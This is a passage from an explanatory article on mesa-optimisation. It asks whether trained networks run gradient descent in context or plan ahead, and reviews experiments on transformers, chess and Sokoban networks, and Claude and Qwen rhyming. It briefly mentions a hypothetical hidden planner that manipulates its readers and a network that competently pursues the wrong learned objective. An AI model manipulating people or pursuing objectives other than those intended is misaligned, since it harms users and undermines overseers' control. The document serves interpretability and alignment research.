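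*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes another difference between evolution and gradient descent. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when their generation dies, and evolution only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next one. Gradient descent keeps its improvements in the weights from one step to the next. Because the weights can store many answers and habits, gradient descent has less need to produce a model that works everything out afresh.

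The dispute revived in 2025, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a criticism of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to a summary posted on LessWrong, one of their objections is that gradient descent controls a network far more finely than natural selection controls an animal.

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post from the same year, compares an organism's genes with a network's weights. Its author planned to argue that genes can easily build a brain that runs the same process in a loop, while weights in a feed-forward network can't, so it would be extremely hard for gradient descent to produce an internal optimiser. The author dropped this argument after learning of experiments suggesting that transformers sometimes run something like gradient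 descent internally. A commenter suggested this happens because an attention layer is already close to one step of gradient descent, so each layer has little to learn. The inability to loop is therefore less of an obstacle for algorithms that suit the architecture, but it may remain a serious one for others, such as searching a tree of plans.

Genes may not correspond to weights. Another commenter compared genes to the code that runs the training, and a brain's learning over a lifetime to the changes in weights during training. On that reading, the AI industry corresponds to evolution, and the origin of human planning is better evidence about what engineers might design than about what gradient descent selects for.

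*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to relying on analogies like the one with evolution once better evidence exists. Most wars have killed fewer than a million people, but nobody should use that fact to estimate a particular war's death toll when there are reports from the war itself. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide when there were no capable networks to examine, but it should count for much less now that researchers can look inside a network and test it.

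### What experiments could settle

The arguments lead to different expectations about what such tests will find.

| Argument | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Varied problems favour search | Networks search more if their training problems were more varied, and they cope well with new ones |
| A search is a short description | A network trained on very few mazes can solve others |
| Looking ahead improves the next guess | The network represents likely later words before it writes the current one, and uses them to choose it |
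| Search costs too much | Networks rely on many special rules, and do badly when the usual regularities are missing |
| Depth limits search | Accuracy falls as more steps depend on one another, and extra layers or written steps help |

In 2020 the contributor who made the look-ahead argument proposed using a beam search outside the model to adjust its guesses, then checking whether they predicted real text better. An improvement would mean the model had been missing something that look-ahead could supply. Without one, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might already look ahead internally or look-ahead might not help predict text.

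The same contributor suggested training a network to solve the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. They proposed choosing examples where always going to the nearest city gives a poor answer. Heuristics should help less on these examples, so success would be better evidence that the network searches. It would still not show that a network trained on ordinary text searches.

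Researchers often look inside a network by training a small program, called a probe, to read some concept from the network's internal numbers. NicholasKees and janus warn that a probe which seems to detect whether a chess king is safe may only be detecting how many pieces are left. Even if the network represents the king's safety, it may not use that information to choose a move. To find out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the move changes, preferably without disturbing what else the network represents about the board. Failing to find search is also weak evidence that the network doesn't search, since it may store its candidates in a form that the probe can't read.

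## Does a model run gradient descent inside when it learns from its prompt?

If a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, a language model will usually translate that word. Researchers call this ability to do a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change of weights, in-context learning. They first noticed it in GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text.

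One explanation of how a model learns from its prompt is that the network runs gradient descent during the forward pass. On this hypothesis, the numbers passing through the network contain a small temporary model of the examples in the prompt. Each layer makes this temporary model fit the examples a little better, and the network then applies it to the new item. If the hypothesis is right, training has produced an optimisation algorithm that no programmer wrote.

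### One layer as one step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how to choose the weights of an attention layer so that it takes exactly one step of gradient descent. Their task is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of numbers x and y, and the network has to predict y for a new x. In the simplest case the temporary model is a single slope w, which predicts wx. Its loss on N examples is

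$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new x is 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. With w starting at 0 and a step size of 0.2, the gradient of the loss is −5, and the first step moves w to 1. The next two steps move it to 1.5 and 1.75. After these three steps, the predictions for x = 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, respectively.

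An attention layer can produce the first of these predictions without ever computing w. Let each example's key be its x and its value be its y, and let the query be 3. Multiplying each key by the query gives scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds the results and scales the total by the step size divided by the number of examples:

$$\frac{0.2}{2}\,(2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$$

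The two methods agree because, at w = 0, the temporary model predicts 0 for everything, so its errors are the y values. The gradient step then adds up products of x and y, and applying the new slope to the query multiplies each product by 3. Attention computes the same sum in a different order.

Later steps need the errors that remain after the earlier ones. In the construction, each layer updates the data instead of the slope, subtracting from every y the part that the latest step has explained. The first layer turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second layer starts again from a slope of 0 on these remainders and finds a further slope of 0.5. The new item's y entry starts at 0 and undergoes the same subtractions, so the network has to reverse its sign at the end.

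| Layers | Remaining y of the two examples | Total slope | Entry for the new item | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.75 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

The network doesn't store the total slope anywhere. The table includes it only to show that the layers and the gradient steps agree.

The construction uses "linear" attention, which leaves out softmax, the step most language models use to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With softmax, the scores of 3 and 6 here would become about 0.05 and 0.95, and the weighted average of 2 and 4 would be 3.9. That average can't exceed 4, however large the new x is. The network could rescale the average afterwards, but it is no longer the sum that a gradient step requires.

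### What small networks learned

To test whether training finds such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on newly generated regression tasks, most of them with ten examples and ten numbers in each x. On 10,000 further tasks, the trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of their construction. The weights were also almost identical after a correction for scale, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either.

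When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer's loss also rose in the same way as the loss after one gradient step. The example above shows why the loss rises. If we double every number in the prompt, the examples become (2, 4) and (4, 8), the new x is 6 and the right answer is 12. The attention formula gives 24, because a step size of 0.2 is now too large and the slope jumps from 0 to 4. A layer that solved regressions some other way would be unlikely to make the same mistakes.

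Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. The researchers matched them with a variant they named GD++, in which each layer also shrinks the inputs, most strongly in the directions where they are largest. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With a shrinking factor of 0.1, the sums become 1.44 and 0.81, which are closer together, so a single step size suits both directions better. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to tune a step size and a shrinking factor for every layer, and averaging the two sets of weights no longer preserved the loss. The match was worse with softmax attention.

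All these networks were trained specifically to learn from examples, but GPT-3 acquired that ability without such training. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues therefore trained small transformers only to predict the next token. Each token was a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The researchers got each new point by rotating the current one, sometimes with a reflection, and usually adding some noise. They drew a new rotation for every sequence, so the network had to infer the rotation from the points so far to predict well. Each point and the one after it serve as an example, like x and y above.

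The results are consistent with a process that has several stages. After training, a probe could read the previous point almost perfectly from the first attention layer's output at the current position. That layer had apparently joined neighbouring points into pairs, which later layers need to fit a rule. When the researchers supplied points already joined into pairs, a single layer of linear attention again learned to carry out one gradient step almost exactly.

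Stacking such layers works less well here because each position can look only at earlier ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, says this amounts to gradient descent on one example after another with a step size that never shrinks, so it may not settle on the best fit. The 2023 paper uses a different construction for deep networks, in which most layers rescale the latest input based on how the earlier inputs vary. One gradient step at the end then nearly reaches the least-squares answer, which is the rule with the smallest total squared error.

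Complete transformers, with softmax and the other usual parts, seemed to do something close to this. As the context grew, the prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the constructed method. The researchers had tuned the method's settings so that it predicted well, not so that it imitated the networks, so the tuning did not guarantee this match.

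They also compared this explanation with a simpler one, that the model uses induction heads, which find earlier tokens similar to the current one and predict whatever followed them. Given (1, 2), (2, 4) and a new x of 3, an induction head would answer roughly 4, because 2 is the nearest x it has seen. Predicting by similarity became less accurate as the researchers added dimensions, while fitting a rule remained accurate. For points with enough dimensions, they could also replace softmax attention with linear attention in any one layer after the first with little loss in performance, whereas a layer that picked out the single best match would depend heavily on softmax.

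The evidence that complete transformers run gradient descent internally is still indirect. It consists mostly of matching error curves and successful probes, and a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In a six-layer linear-attention network, researchers reduced 3,200 weights per attention head in each layer to 16 numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. Even then, they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as their proposed algorithm.

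### When training finds the solution and when it doesn't

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked under what conditions training arrives at the one-step solution. They studied one layer of linear attention, trained by idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In their sequences, each coordinate of a point moves round a circle at its own constant speed, so its distance from zero never changes.

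They prove that training does produce a network that performs one gradient step if the weights start in a simple diagonal pattern and the first point of each sequence meets a certain statistical condition. The condition holds when the point's coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution around zero. But the resulting network's prediction for a coordinate is on average only a fifth of the true value, however long the sequences are.

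The predictions go wrong because the same step size applies to every coordinate. When the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1, Zheng and colleagues' formula implies that, after a long context, the network multiplies the correct answer for each coordinate by r²/5, where r is the coordinate's distance from zero. A coordinate at distance 1 comes out at 20% of its true size, one at distance 2 at 80%, and one at distance 3 at 180%. Training settles on this step size because large coordinates contribute most to the squared error. If the first point instead has a single non-zero coordinate, always of the same size, one step size is enough and the predictions converge to the truth.

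Zheng and colleagues proved that training does not lead to plain gradient descent when every sequence starts from the same point, with all coordinates equal to 1. Their simulations suggest that it leads to a version that first transforms the inputs, similar to GD++. When they tried random starting weights, the trained weights still had the diagonal structure, but with a separate step size for each coordinate, and the predictions were no better.

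So a network can run a step of gradient descent and still give poor answers. A modest change in the training data can also change which algorithm it learns. Ordinary text is much more varied than these sequences, and no theorem of this kind applies to a full-sized language model.

### Does any of this apply to language models?

A critic had hoped the 2022 paper would explain how GPT learns from examples, but was disappointed. In the critic's example, the prompt gives three questions about capitals with their answers, then asks for the capital of Germany. The model already has "Berlin" in its weights, so the examples only show that the user wants a correct answer rather than more questions. A regression prompt, by contrast, contains all the data and leaves no doubt about what the user wants. The critic had most wanted to learn how a list of capitals would become a problem that gradient descent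 can solve, which remains unclear.

The critic accepted the result for a single layer of linear attention but thought it unsurprising, because one gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, which a linear layer could be expected to represent. This understates the result somewhat because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the output of "linear" attention is not a linear function of all its input tokens. In the doubled example, the answer went from 3 to 24, whereas multiplying by a fixed matrix would only have doubled it. For fixed examples, the layer's answer is linear in the new x, with a slope that the examples determine.

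The critic's objection to the deeper networks is harder to answer. Two models can have the same loss without running the same algorithm, so a stricter test is whether their predictions respond in the same way to small changes in the input. A single linear layer passed this test, but deeper networks and networks with softmax matched plain gradient descent less well. GD++ restored the match for deep linear networks, but the critic worried that it had adjustable parameters and that the researchers might have searched for a method that fitted. The critic also asked why a single layer didn't use GD++ if it is better. GD++ shrinks the inputs, which helps only the next layer, and a one-layer network doesn't have one.

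Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA, a real language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it between one and eight labelled examples of tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. They also trained copies of the model on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent and tested them without the examples in the prompt. On most tasks, learning from the prompt gave better accuracy. On the news task, training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to the model's accuracy with a few examples in its prompt. The two procedures' lists of the ten most probable next tokens also overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

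Shen and colleagues think the model probably uses the examples to recognise the task and then relies on what it has already learned about that task. That would explain why eight examples help so much more in a prompt than when the model is trained on them, and it is consistent with the critic's point about capitals.

They also tested the effect of changing the order of the examples. A gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but language models often change their answers when the order changes. This rules out averaged gradient descent, but not gradient descent that takes one example at a time. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 6), which no single slope fits, and the step size is again 0.2. Taking them in this order gives a slope of 2.48, while the reverse order gives 2.32. Shen and colleagues therefore trained copies of LLaMA with methods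 that depend on the order, and found that the original model was still much more sensitive to the order of examples in its prompt than the copies were to the order of their training examples.

Their other evidence from LLaMA is weaker. In a model of LLaMA's size, the 2022 construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and two matrices with no zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros.

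The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that learning from a prompt is the same as training the whole network on the examples. They are weaker evidence against the original hypothesis, in which the network fits only a small temporary model. Shen and colleagues also trained just the value weights of a single layer, where earlier papers suggested the temporary model might be, and again found a gap between this training and learning from a prompt. They could not try every possible part of the network, and they conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

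### Rewriting a forward pass as a weight update

Shen and colleagues set out to test a stronger claim that Dai and colleagues had made about GPT models, that learning from the prompt is a hidden form of fine-tuning. A gradient update to a linear model can be written as linear attention, and Dai and colleagues reversed this to treat attention as a gradient update. The critic objected that this would make every attention layer an optimiser by definition, and compared it to calling a rock in a pipe an optimiser that wants to reduce the flow of water.

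Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) later proved a similar but mathematically exact result in *Learning without training*. They consider an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network, and prove that the two give the same output without a context as with one if a particular small change is made to the ordinary network's weights. For example, suppose a unit with weight 3 receives 2 from the attention layer without the context and 2.5 with it. With the context, the unit outputs 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. Without the context, a unit with weight 3.75 would also output 3.75 × 2 = 7.5, so the context has the same effect as raising the weight from 3 to 3.75.

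Dherin and colleagues argue that this may help explain how models learn from prompts. But the same arithmetic works for an untrained network with random weights, where the equivalent weight change would not improve anything. The identity shows that a context can do whatever this kind of weight change can do. Showing that the network optimises would also require evidence that the changes systematically reduce some error. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and leaves the study of models trained on language to future work.

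### Other ways to fit the examples

One can also fit a line without gradient descent. For (1, 2) and (2, 4), the products of x and y add up to 10 and the squares of x add up to 5, so dividing 10 by 5 gives the slope of 2 directly. It can be hard to tell from a network's answers which method it uses, since any method that approximates the least-squares line well gives much the same answers.

Shen and colleagues recount that Akyürek and colleagues found behaviour like gradient descent only in small transformers, while larger ones behaved more like exact least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues maintained that larger transformers also use gradient descent, with added transformations of the data. According to *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), most constructions use gradient descent because attention already computes the products that gradient descent requires.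 This makes gradient descent convenient for theorists, and perhaps for training, but it doesn't show that trained networks use it.

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that calculates the least-squares answer directly. The transformer does the division using layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a layer's numbers. Trained networks of the same design fitted the answers well but appeared to use some further mechanism, and one of them may not have done the division in the proposed way. More than three years after the first experiments, the paper calls the evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear".

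Two other lines of work avoid the problem of interpretation by making the steps explicit. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) has the network write out its successive estimates of the rule, which for our example would be 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Each pass can then start from the previous estimate, and a reader can check the steps. The other approach builds the solver into the network. The 2023 paper introduced a "mesa-layer" that solves a least-squares problem exactly at every token, and a two-layer network containing one outperformed ordinary seven-layer transformers on the synthetic sequences. *MesaNet* (2025) applies the idea to language and reports that, at every size tested, its networks had the best or second-best average score on benchmarks for recalling information from the context. Like the layers that Sun and colleagues built, these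 networks don't show whether an ordinary transformer develops such a solver.

### Would it make the model a learned optimiser?

Von Oswald and colleagues use the word "mesa-optimizer" in both papers. In the later one, they explain that the word emphasises that the mechanism comes from training rather than design, and they present their networks as a concrete toy model of what Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory.

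There is a good case for calling such a model an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to run a search guided by an internal objective, and they count the trainer, which usually runs gradient descent, as one. If many steps of gradient descent on a network's weights are a search, many steps on a temporary model should also count as one. The objective is also clear in the worked example, where the remaining y values are the temporary model's errors and the sum of their squares falls from 20 to 5 and then to 1.25.

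The case that the model contains an optimiser is weaker if it takes only a single gradient step, because a single step compares no candidates. A network that divides 10 by 5 to get the slope doesn't try out candidates either. Whether the model contains an optimiser would then depend on which algorithm it uses, even though the choice makes no difference to its answers. Someone who cares about what the model might do has little reason to care which algorithm it uses.

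Flint's definition leads to a less expected conclusion, that the training loop is an optimising system but its inner counterpart, at least in the 2022 construction, is not. In that construction, the entry for the new item is −3 after the first layer. If somebody changes it to −1 at that point, the later layers still subtract 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and the prediction approaches 4 instead of 6. The later layers cannot correct the change because each works only on the remainders and the original examples are gone, whereas the training loop keeps its data.

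The most important objection is that the temporary model's objective is only to fit the examples in the prompt. In Skalse's terms, the network solves an optimisation problem, but we can't infer from this whether it steers its surroundings. It has no preference about which numbers the prompt contains. If the user changes the examples to (1, 3) and (2, 6), it fits a slope of 3 just as readily. It doesn't try to get easier examples, and it doesn't keep the slope for the next prompt. A learned optimiser of this kind would have none of the motives in the 2020 story about a hidden planner that manipulates its readers.

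The worry that a learned objective may differ from the intended one also applies on a small scale, and the 2023 paper contains an example. After training transformers on sequences of points, the researchers gave them regression tasks, with each x followed by its y. More examples improved the predictions, but the networks had learned to pair every token with the one before it. For our two examples, the prompt would read 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. A network that treats all neighbours as pairs would fit the correct pairs, 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, but also the false pairs, 2 with 2 and 4 with 3. The best single slope for those four pairs is 1.04, which gives a prediction of 3.12 instead of 6. Training hadn't penalised this pairing because every neighbouring pair in the training sequences was an example of the rule.

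As in the maze with the red doors, the network competently pursues the wrong objective. Here the only consequence is a bad prediction, and the researchers reduced the problem by training a special token to separate the examples.

The objective could also be something other than fitting examples. Some prompts contain a model's earlier attempts at a task, with a score for each, and ask for a better attempt. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, prove that attention can combine such attempts in proportion to their scores, much as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, does. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. A network that worked this way would push its next answer towards whatever scored well. The scores come from outside the network, so whoever writes them into the prompt would decide what it optimises for.

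## Do trained networks look ahead and plan?

A network that fits a rule to the examples in its prompt doesn't need to consider what it will write later. The look-ahead argument of 2020 predicted something closer to planning: a model that works out a likely later word, such as "marigold", and picks its next word accordingly. Researchers have since looked for this in networks that play games and in language models. When they write about planning, they can mean any of three things:

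- The network represents a future step, so its internal numbers contain information about something it will write or do later.
- The network uses that representation to choose its present step.
- The network compares several possible futures, scores them and takes the step that leads to the best one.

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a LessWrong discussion of research at the AI company Anthropic, one of the researchers gives the example of asking Anthropic's model Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. Claude answers "An astronomer", where "An" depends on the word after it. If its internal numbers already contain "astronomer" before Claude writes "An", it represents a future step. If removing "astronomer" from them changes "An" to "A", Claude also uses that representation. It compares futures only if it scores "An astronomer" against an alternative such as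 "A stargazer" before it writes the first word. Only a network that compares futures fully meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of search.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Probes can show whether a network represents a future step. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the numbers at one point inside it, and train the probe to predict something from those numbers, such as the word that will end the next line. The probe is usually linear, so it only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. This is too simple to work out a rhyme or a chess move, so if the probe succeeds, the network has probably computed most of the answer already. As a check, researchers can train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

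A probe's success at predicting a model's future tokens is only weak evidence that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although counting in twos requires no plan.

Researchers test whether the network uses what it represents by changing some of its internal numbers during a forward pass. Ablation sets the numbers to zero. Steering adds the average difference between the numbers produced by two kinds of input, such as lines that end in "-ight" and lines that end in "-ing". In activation patching, researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy the numbers at one place from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the second run's answer changes, the network was relying on something at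 that place.

### Strong chess without explicit search

Most strong chess programs play out many lines of moves, estimate who is winning at the end of each, and choose a move accordingly. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a transformer could play without such a search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading program that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained transformers of up to 270 million weights to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. Their software runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

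In fast games on Lichess, the largest model reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorised positions can't explain the result. The software compares about 30 candidate moves in a typical position, but each forward pass scores only one of them, and the software never plays out the moves that would follow.

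Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and a similar program, Leela Chess Zero. Each program played in two versions, one with its usual search and one with only its policy network, which gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass.

| Player | Search outside the network | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
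| AlphaZero's policy network | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 566 points to Leela's rating. On the usual rating scale, a player with that advantage wins about 96% of the available game points, so Leela plays much worse with a single pass through its network than with the full search.

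We can't tell from the ratings how a network reaches its level when it plays alone. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn a good approximation of Stockfish's estimates, which come from a search. But a network can reproduce the results of a search without carrying one out. The 2022 post against inner search expresses a suspicion that AlphaZero's network does this.

### A future move inside Leela

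Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of the chess engine Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The version they used is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, trained on an earlier model's searches. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could see what it stores at a particular square.

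To find positions in which simple rules would fail, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept only the remaining ones that Leela itself solved, which left 22,500. In one of these, moving White's knight to g6 makes sense only because Black has to capture it with a pawn and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter before any piece has moved there. To test this, the researchers made a second version of each position, with a small change that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square at a time from the changed position into the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most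 sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the square the researchers had altered and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

They also found a likely route for this information. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square (from h4 to g6 in the example). The network has about 1.5 million such connections. When the researchers set only this one to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

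Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. Blocking the information those heads move from h4 should hide the consequences of having a rook there. Similar changes had an effect at least as large in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move. A simple probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

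This is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. The evidence applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solves. The effects were weaker in the 17% of these puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares it with other lines.

A network can also look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles that a chess network "forgets", to find out whether its look-ahead fails on them or works but doesn't determine the move. It concludes that learned priors (preferences acquired in training) can override look-ahead.

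### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these studies is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its internal numbers from one step to the next, which lets it refine a plan over time.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes that predict which direction the player or a box will move at each square of the grid. The researchers tested the probes on hard levels that a player can't solve by always making the move that looks best at the moment, and left out the first five steps of each game because the plan was still forming. They also used the probes to edit the plan inside the network. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), other probing work found that this kind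 of representation is causal, meaning the network's behaviour depends on it.

The same paper reports that the network's solve rate improves by 4.7% when it receives the first view of a level ten times before it has to move. A network that only reacted to the current board would gain little from the repetition. So the Sokoban network, like Leela, represents future steps and uses them. But neither network learned from text, and both games have fixed rules and a clear goal.

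### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Anthropic's researchers studied how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

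In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for part of the network, built from 30 million "features", which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. Because the replacement was imperfect, they used it to form hypotheses, which they then tested by intervening in the original model.

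Researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the line ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound, the line ended in "jaguar". The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the added word in 70% of cases.

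These changes affect the last word, which comes much later than the line break. To show that the model uses its planned word to choose earlier ones, the researchers also had to look at the words in between. In this couplet, the "rabbit" feature activated features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like". When they suppressed "rabbit", this part of the line changed too, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

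Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tool may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had further training to make it an assistant, so we can't attribute its planning to training on text prediction alone.

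### Preparing for later tokens without planning

When a language model is trained to predict the next token, the loss covers its predictions at every position in the text. Later predictions can use numbers that the network computed at earlier tokens. Training therefore adjusts the weights partly according to how the computation at one token affects later predictions, not only the prediction of the very next token.

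Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which a model's present computation can help it later. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but may help with later ones. With "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained some models "myopically", so that each update ignored the effect of present computation on later predictions. If these models do as well as ordinary ones, pre-caching isn't needed.

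They first tried a task in which pre-caching should help. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and the result of a biased coin toss zₙ, which is 0 or 1. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

If the coin gives 0, the answer is the current number. If it gives 1, the network needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which a small two-layer network can't compute accurately all at once. It does better if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores it. In one version the coin gave 1 only 1% of the time, so there was a 90% chance that a particular sine would never be used. The ordinary network still learned to store the sines, and had an error of 0.096. The myopic network's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

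On ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but a noticeable amount in Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights. Pre-caching need not be planning, because a network can store a value, such as a sine, for use in a later answer without representing what that answer will be.

Conversely, a probe may predict later tokens even though the network has done nothing to prepare for them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes tests of probes that predict up to five tokens ahead in Google's Gemma 2. Pre-cached features contributed less to these predictions than features that help with the next token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained similar probes on three larger models while the models continued ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead,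 the probes did no better than a guess based only on how common each token is.

A model's internal computation can contain information about tokens it has not yet produced, and how far ahead that information extends depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on artificial grammars with models trained to find paths. In the grammar models, the computation before the first output token contained information mainly about the next few tokens. In the path-finding models, it also contained a good deal about later ones. This makes sense, since the right first turn on a route depends on the destination. However, the measurement shows only that the models represent this information, not that they use it.

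### Does planning grow with model size?

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this wouldn't count as planning.

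In the main task, models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "accountant" calls for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When the researchers removed the features for the planned word, the models wrote "an" less often. When they made those features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, it succeeded much more often. This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which had some of the right features but often too few active.

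A similar task shows that a model can represent a later word without using it to choose earlier words. Given a subtraction problem about dogs leaving a group, models with fewer than 14 billion weights could calculate that one dog was left, but they still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The Qwen models planned much less when they wrote couplets. They usually started the second line without preparing for its last word. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused the network to attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced this sound with another, the 14-billion-parameter model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before it also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. The researchers did find signs of planning for short phrases, such as "in the night".

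In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. At the end of the first line, they steered each model from one rhyme to another. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

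They then took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. Even the smallest models therefore seemed to choose words in the middle of the line to set up the rhyme, though the effect was weaker in them.

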